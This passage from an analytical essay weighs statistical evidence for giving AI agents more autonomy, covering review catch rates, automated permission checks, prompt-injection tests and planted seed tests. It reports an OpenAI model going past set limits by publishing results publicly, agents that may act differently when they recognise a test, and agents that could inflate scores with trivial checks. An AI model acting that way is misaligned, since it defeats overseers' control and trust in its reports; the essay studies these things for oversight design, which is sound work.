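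### How often a poor agent would pass

The shortest promotion period in Bara's framework is three cycles. In his invented example, a six-person team gives the AI five unit tests (small programs that check other code) to write in a two-week cycle. If a team delegated five such tasks every cycle, the agent would do 15 in three cycles. One error in 15 tasks is 6.7 per cent, so the agent would have to make no errors to meet a target of below 2 per cent.

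An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, two and a half times the rate the team wants, makes no errors in 15 tasks with a probability of 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. It would pass almost every second time. The result depends heavily on how many tasks a cycle contains:

| Tasks per cycle | Tasks in three cycles | Errors allowed | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 5% | Chance of passing for an agent that fails 1% |
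|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 63% | 91% |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 46% | 86% |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 19% | 88% |
| 100 | 300 | 5 | 0.2% | 92% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent, that none is critical and that reviewers notice every one. At 1,000 tasks a month, the server agent would do about 1,400 in three cycles, and with a 5 per cent failure rate it would almost never pass. The three-cycle requirement is therefore a severe test for one team's agent, while another team's agent has close to an even chance of passing.

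Repeating the test weakens it further. If the team starts a new three-cycle period after each failure, the agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts, which take 24 weeks.

The longest period can provide even less evidence than the shortest. Promotion to tier 4 takes eight cycles at tier 3, where people check only a sample of tasks. If the agent does five tasks per cycle and the team samples 20 per cent, the rate Bara recommends for teams without past data, people check 8 of the 40 tasks. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time would have a 66 per cent chance of passing all eight checks. Automated checks or later use may reveal errors outside the sample. In Bara's example, both sampled unit tests are fine, but the team finds a faulty unsampled one when it combines its code, and then raises the sampling rate from 15 to 25 per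 cent.

Bara would probably describe these numbers as starting values. He calls his cycle counts and sampling rates reasoned estimates that need calibration, and he refers teams to statistical quality control once they have data. He could add that a mistaken promotion to tier 2 does limited harm, because a person still reviews everything there. Both points are fair, and the other authors could say the same of the numbers they leave open.

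Adjusting the number of cycles doesn't help unless the team also counts checked tasks. A team needs 59 checked tasks without an error to keep an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time from having a 5 per cent or greater chance of passing. At five tasks a cycle, that takes 12 cycles (24 weeks) if the team reviews every task, or 59 cycles (more than two years) if it reviews a 20 per cent sample. But an agent that fails only 1 per cent of the time would still fail this stricter test about 45 per cent of the time.

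### Five questions for every scheme

| | Bara | Weber and Taneja | Malik | Khan and K S | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does somebody other than the agent and its approver find the failures? | Only in part, through automated checks and later use | Only if there is a separate quality score | Partly, through checks on the devices | Partly, but the agent usually chooses the check | Recommended |
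| Is the sample large enough for the claim? | Not assured, because the rule counts cycles | Unknown, as the window has no stated size | Unknown | No minimum | Left to the policy |
| Does the record belong to one version? | Not under the promotion rule | No | Not under the promotion rule | Yes, with new tests after an upgrade | Yes |
| Does it match the next level's tasks? | By type of task | By skill | By category of incident | By class of task, but the test set doesn't exist yet | Required |
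| Can the measure improve without the agent? | Yes, if reviewers find fewer errors | Yes, if reviewers correct less | Yes, if the agents take easier incidents | Yes, if the agent runs trivial checks | Depends on the evidence chosen |

Malik's system comes closest to finding failures independently in real operations. After each repair, a separate verification agent tests the device and monitors it for a time. But it compares the result with success criteria that the system's planning agent wrote. If the planning agent misdiagnoses a fault and sets the wrong criteria, the repair could count as a success until customers complain.

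The system in *The Digital Apprentice* stores each correction and uses it to steer later outputs, so the agent's behaviour can change within hours even though the model stays the same. This is a good way to learn, but a single window may then cover several slightly different agents. In Khan and K S's scheme, a company would rerun the same tasks after every model upgrade and demote the agent if it did worse. That is practical where tasks are easy to repeat, though it would miss rare disasters.

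Sorting the record by skill or category prevents the crudest mismatches, such as using successful restarts to justify letting an agent delete things, but it doesn't ensure that the recorded tasks match the new ones in difficulty or kind. At Malik's level 4, for example, an agent may rewrite its own procedures, and a long record of following them is poor evidence that it can write good ones. Shajari's scheme handles this problem best, at least in theory. He says practice trading with imaginary money may support a claim that an agent respects its limits, but not that it can cope with partly filled orders, so the next step should be small live trades. He also concedes that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently in live use, and that his formulas don't allow for this.

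Somebody could inflate each measure in a different way. In Malik's system, an intake agent decides which incidents the other agents may handle alone. If it sends more of the hard ones to engineers, the success rate on the rest rises even though no agent has learned anything. Similarly, easier tasks could lower the server agent's escalation rate. Sending hard incidents to engineers may be the right way to run a network, but the higher success rate that results isn't a reason to let the agents handle those incidents.

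Khan and K S's prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so even a failed check currently counts as proof. Fixing this is first on their list of improvements. An agent could still score well easily after the fix, because their rules accept a check that the edited code merely compiles or loads. Formal tests made up only 4.5 per cent of the checks in their sessions. A coding agent that compiled its work after every edit could raise its score from 42 per cent to the 95 per cent target without writing better code.

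## How strong must the evidence be to raise a grade, and to lower one?

None of those five schemes gives a threshold calculated from how much harm a mistake would do. The server company can calculate one for its own decision about whether to raise the agent's autonomy level by dropping the approval step.

### When dropping review pays

Suppose each review takes an engineer two minutes and costs $2, and a serious failure costs $50,000 on average, though the worst could cost $2 million. Let *q* be the share of the agent's proposals that would cause a serious failure if they ran, and *c* the share of those that reviewers catch.

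Without review, each proposal costs the company 50,000*q* on average. With review, it costs $2 plus the failures that reviewers miss, or 2 + 50,000*q*(1 − *c*). Dropping review is therefore cheaper only if

*q* < 2/(50,000*c*).

At 40,000 proposals a year, review costs $80,000, so it has to prevent 1.6 serious failures a year to pay for itself.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a rule of the same form for when an agent should ask for help, except that they assume the person is always right, so *c* is 1. They also trained a small model to do the calculation. When they gave the model the accuracy of its predictions, it chose correctly in every test but one. Without that figure, it generated its own and chose correctly only about 84 per cent of the time. The company is also missing a figure. The formula is easy to calculate, but it needs *q*, and the owner has only an upper bound for *q*, which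 is the log's 1.5 in 10,000 divided by 1 − *c*.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Dropping review pays if *q* is below (per 10,000) | Highest *q* compatible with the log (per 10,000) | Clean reviewed changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 2.9 | 1.8 | 11,800 (under 4 months) |
| 59.6%, as in Yan's study | 0.67 | 3.8 | 111,000 (nearly 3 years) |
| 90% | 0.44 | 15 | 675,000 (17 years) |

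The current log supports dropping review only if the reviewers catch less than about 21 per cent of dangerous proposals. If the reviewers are careful, the log falls short by a factor of 35.

So the owner can win her argument only by showing that her reviewers were nearly useless. An agent at the bound in the first row makes about seven dangerous proposals a year, and the reviewers stop one of them. Dropping the reviewers saves $80,000 and adds about $48,000 in failures, but failures would then cost the company about $350,000 a year. It needs a safeguard that works, such as the holding area for deleted files. The functions concerned also need a stricter assurance grade, unless they already have one because of the low catch rate.

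The $2 may also be too high, because a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent probably isn't spending two minutes on each proposal. If he clicks after three seconds, his time costs about 5 cents, and the limit falls to 0.07 in 10,000, which the log can't support. Poor review that costs almost nothing may be worth keeping, unless waiting and interruptions bring its real cost back towards $2.

### What the rule leaves out

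Because the rule uses average cost, it treats forty losses of $50,000 as equal to one loss of $2 million, but a company that could survive the smaller losses might not survive the large one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the confidence required before an agent may act alone should never fall as an action becomes more severe. Putting $2 million into the formula partly achieves this, since the limit with careful reviewers becomes about 1 in 900,000. But the formula still assigns a dollar value to losses that money can't reverse. For those, I think the company should limit the worst outcome by design instead of relying on averages.

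The $50,000 also includes only the company's own loss. If each failure costs its customers another $450,000, the limit for careful reviewers falls from 0.44 to 0.044 in 10,000. A company that doesn't have to compensate its customers has little reason to include their losses in the calculation.

Needless restriction also does harm, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for raising a grade. A security patch that waits overnight for approval leaves a server exposed. If delay costs $3 per change on top of the $2, the limit rises to 1.1 in 10,000. Anthropic reports that programmers at Team and Enterprise customers who use its automated check ship about 25 per cent more code changes, though the most productive ones may have adopted it first. People also bypass tedious controls. One customer, Gusto, adopted the check because its engineers had tired of approving requests and were bypassing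 permission checks altogether.

Anthropic's automated check is a compromise between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. A fast first stage looks at every action that the standing rules haven't already allowed, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of a set of real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the first rate to 0.4 per cent but raised the second to 17 per cent.

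That suits programmers whose mistakes are mostly easy to undo. For the server company, using the first stage alone would cause about 3,200 more needless blocks a year, costing about $6,500 at $2 each. This stricter setting would save more than it costs if the agent made more than about 1.2 dangerous proposals a year. That threshold is rough because the estimate of misses is based on only 52 actions.

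### Why one failure can outweigh thousands of clean actions

Suppose the owner thinks that, without review, her agent would cause a serious failure in either 1 of 100,000 changes (a good agent) or 1 of 10,000 (a poor one). If reviewers catch 90 per cent of these failures, then under the rule she should drop review only if she is at least 62 per cent sure that the agent is good.

She starts out 50 per cent confident that the agent is good. The 19,400 clean changes are only 1.2 times as likely with a good agent as with a poor one, because the reviewers would have stopped most of a poor agent's failures. Her confidence rises to 54 per cent, so review stays in place.

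Another owner is 80 per cent sure that her agent is good and has already dropped review. The agent then causes one serious failure, of a kind that a poor agent is ten times as likely to cause as a good one. Her confidence falls to 29 per cent, and she should bring review back. It would take about 256,000 clean changes in the first owner's reviewed log, or more than six years' work, to offset one such failure.

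Giving an agent too much autonomy can also do more harm than giving it too little. Restoring full review for a month costs about $6,700, so it is worth doing if it has more than a 13 per cent chance of preventing a $50,000 failure. The company can lift an unnecessary restriction the next month, but it may never recover a deleted database. So it makes sense that Weber and Taneja let their system demote an agent by itself but require a recorded human decision to promote one.

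Using an average estimate instead of the 95 per cent bound would lower the estimated rate, but not enough for a promotion. An owner who only wants the lowest average cost could reasonably object that the bound is too cautious for promotions, since the true rate is probably lower. If she starts by treating every value of *q* as equally likely, her average estimate after the log is a third of the bound. With careful reviewers, that is about 5 in 10,000, which is more than ten times the limit.

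Before a failure can lower an agent's grade, somebody has to establish that the agent caused it and how. An outage an hour after a patch might come from a failing disk. The company can restrict the agent while it investigates, preferably only in the functions that could share the fault.

Even 100 good agents working without review would cause about 39 serious failures a year between them, and about a third of the agents would have at least one. If every failure meant permanent restriction, the company would gradually restrict agents that deserved their autonomy. Restricted agents therefore need a way to regain it. That has to depend on finding the cause of the failure, removing it and testing the repair, because building another clean record would take years.

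### Anthropic replaces one safeguard with another

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions. This raised the agent's autonomy level for many users, because the agent could now work without a person's approval. But Anthropic was replacing a safeguard, which requires less evidence than removing one. If the new check catches more dangerous actions than the old review and costs no more, switching is an improvement whatever the agent's failure rate, so there is no need to establish *q*.

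Most of the support for the switch comes from the experiment with paid testers, who caught far fewer planted commands than the check did. Anthropic also cited real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the check contained serious unrequested harm. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, as deleting rows from a live database would. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

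To turn these figures into the risk of an ordinary session, one needs to know how often each kind was flagged, and Anthropic doesn't give that. Suppose the system flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions:

| Automated sessions flagged, per 1,000 | Harmful manual sessions, per 1,000 | Harmful automated sessions, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 26 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
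| 40 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

If automated sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often, the advantage would disappear, and beyond that it would reverse. This could happen because an agent that doesn't stop for approval may run for longer, which gives the safety system more to flag. The system may also flag attempts that the check then blocked, which would raise the number of flagged sessions without adding any harm. But longer sessions get more work done, so a comparison per action could favour the check even where a comparison per session didn't. Neither comparison includes harm in sessions that nobody flagged.

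The groups weren't random either. The sessions took place in May and June, before the check became the default, so a user or an administrator had chosen it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it graded. With 1,000 of each kind, a difference of 63 to 24 would be much too large to attribute to chance, but with 100 of each, a difference of 6 to 2 could easily be chance.

Anthropic could have run a better test by turning the check on early for a random selection of accounts and grading a random sample of all their sessions. If the true rates were 0.63 and 0.24 per 1,000, about 45,000 sessions in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

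Two outside tests add some evidence, though less than they seem to. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which hostile text was used to try to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with the check on, but only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so fewer than one success would be expected even with the check off. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks it had missed, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version caught. Because Anthropic had not seen the second set, this is decent evidence that the repair works on more than the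 attacks it was built for.

I find the case for the switch fairly convincing for the average Claude Code user, mainly because the gap in the tester experiment is so large. The case is much weaker for someone who reads every command. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but noted that its published data were specific to Claude Code. Office work has a different operational profile, so the comparison needs to be repeated there.

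### OpenAI withdraws a model and brings it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a demotion. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes went past limits that its users or its environment had set. Once, it followed a benchmark's general instructions and published results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour, and the company suspended internal use.

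OpenAI reports no failure rate, and it didn't need one to justify stopping. A few incidents were enough to show that the model could do things its safeguards were supposed to prevent, and the downside of stopping was a delay to internal work.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

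The replay is a useful but lenient test, since the situations came from the same kind of incidents that guided the repairs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept any of them back for testing, as Apollo did with its second set of attacks. It also warns that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay, so a run without problems may be partly due to luck.

The weeks without a serious circumvention came after the decision, so they can justify only continuing the deployment. Even for that, they are hard to weigh without knowing how many sessions the model ran. If it had run 2,000, the upper bound would be 1.5 serious circumventions per 1,000 sessions, provided that the monitor notices them. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to cut needless interruptions, so the sessions don't all come from the same system. Still, the evidence had to support only limited use by OpenAI's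 own staff, under a monitor that could interrupt the model.

The value of an interruption depends on the response to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026), describes another OpenAI incident in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours after that.

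### Planting tests among real work

Airports have planted false dangers for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener responds. Many countries now require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

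The best evidence on whether threat image projection works as a measurement comes from a European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, the paper recommends at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

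The server company's 50 seeds are enough to check whether the team is paying attention, but they come to only about 17 for each of its three reviewers, which is too few to single anyone out. Giving each reviewer 100 would take 300 seeds, or 1.5 per cent of the 20,000 proposals. That is about half the share of bags that carried a projected image at the airport.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the projections also did better in the covert tests, but they found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise old ones. A company should therefore retire its easiest seeds and treat the measured catch rate as probably too high. An overestimate is on the safe side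 only when the owner is estimating how the agent would do alone.

The test should also cover the whole route from the agent to the reviewer. If an automated filter passes half of the dangerous proposals to a person who catches 90 per cent of those, the catch rate in the rule is 45 per cent, unless the filter itself blocks the other half. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers at AI companies. They report that monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. They found no published test of the human reviewers behind such monitors.

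### Audits, trial runs and outsiders

Seeds measure the reviewers, so the company needs other methods to measure the agent, such as a blind audit, in which the auditor judges changes without knowing who made them. Including some of the engineers' own changes provides a baseline. Two bad changes among 200 by the agent would look alarming alone, but less so if the auditor also found six among 200 by the engineers.

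In a trial run without effect, the agent makes every decision, but the system carries out none of them, or carries them out only on a copy. Anthropic measured needless blocks in roughly this way, by running its check on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. A big advantage for the server company is that it doesn't have to adjust for mistakes that reviewers catch. With careful reviewers, supporting the limit of 0.44 in 10,000 takes 675,000 clean changes under review but only 67,500 in a trial run, which five copies of the agent could complete in about four months. Somebody has to judge the results, though, and the agent's earlier mistakes don't affect its later work unless the copy carries the damage forward.

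Staged exposure starts where mistakes cost least. Solving the rule for loss gives the largest average loss per failure at which the present log already supports dropping review. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of failures, that limit is about $1,400. Changes to test machines might fall below it. If only a tenth of the log concerns such changes, the limit drops to about $140, because the rest of the log may be weak evidence about them. Each stage then produces a record of unreviewed work to inform the next, and the company should decide in advance what would end a stage.

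The owner who wants to drop the approval step shouldn't write the seeds, pick the audit sample or decide which failures count. US rules offer a precedent by requiring clinical laboratories, under threat of sanctions, to test samples alongside those of real patients without knowing the expected results. Pistillo and colleagues want independent or government assessors to examine what AI companies report about their own oversight. Their employer does this kind of work, so they have an interest in the recommendation, but they also report problems with such an assessment. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. The server company could avoid the second problem by fixing the scope in the contract, and it could let the assessor keep a set of test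 tasks that neither the owner nor the agent's vendor sees.
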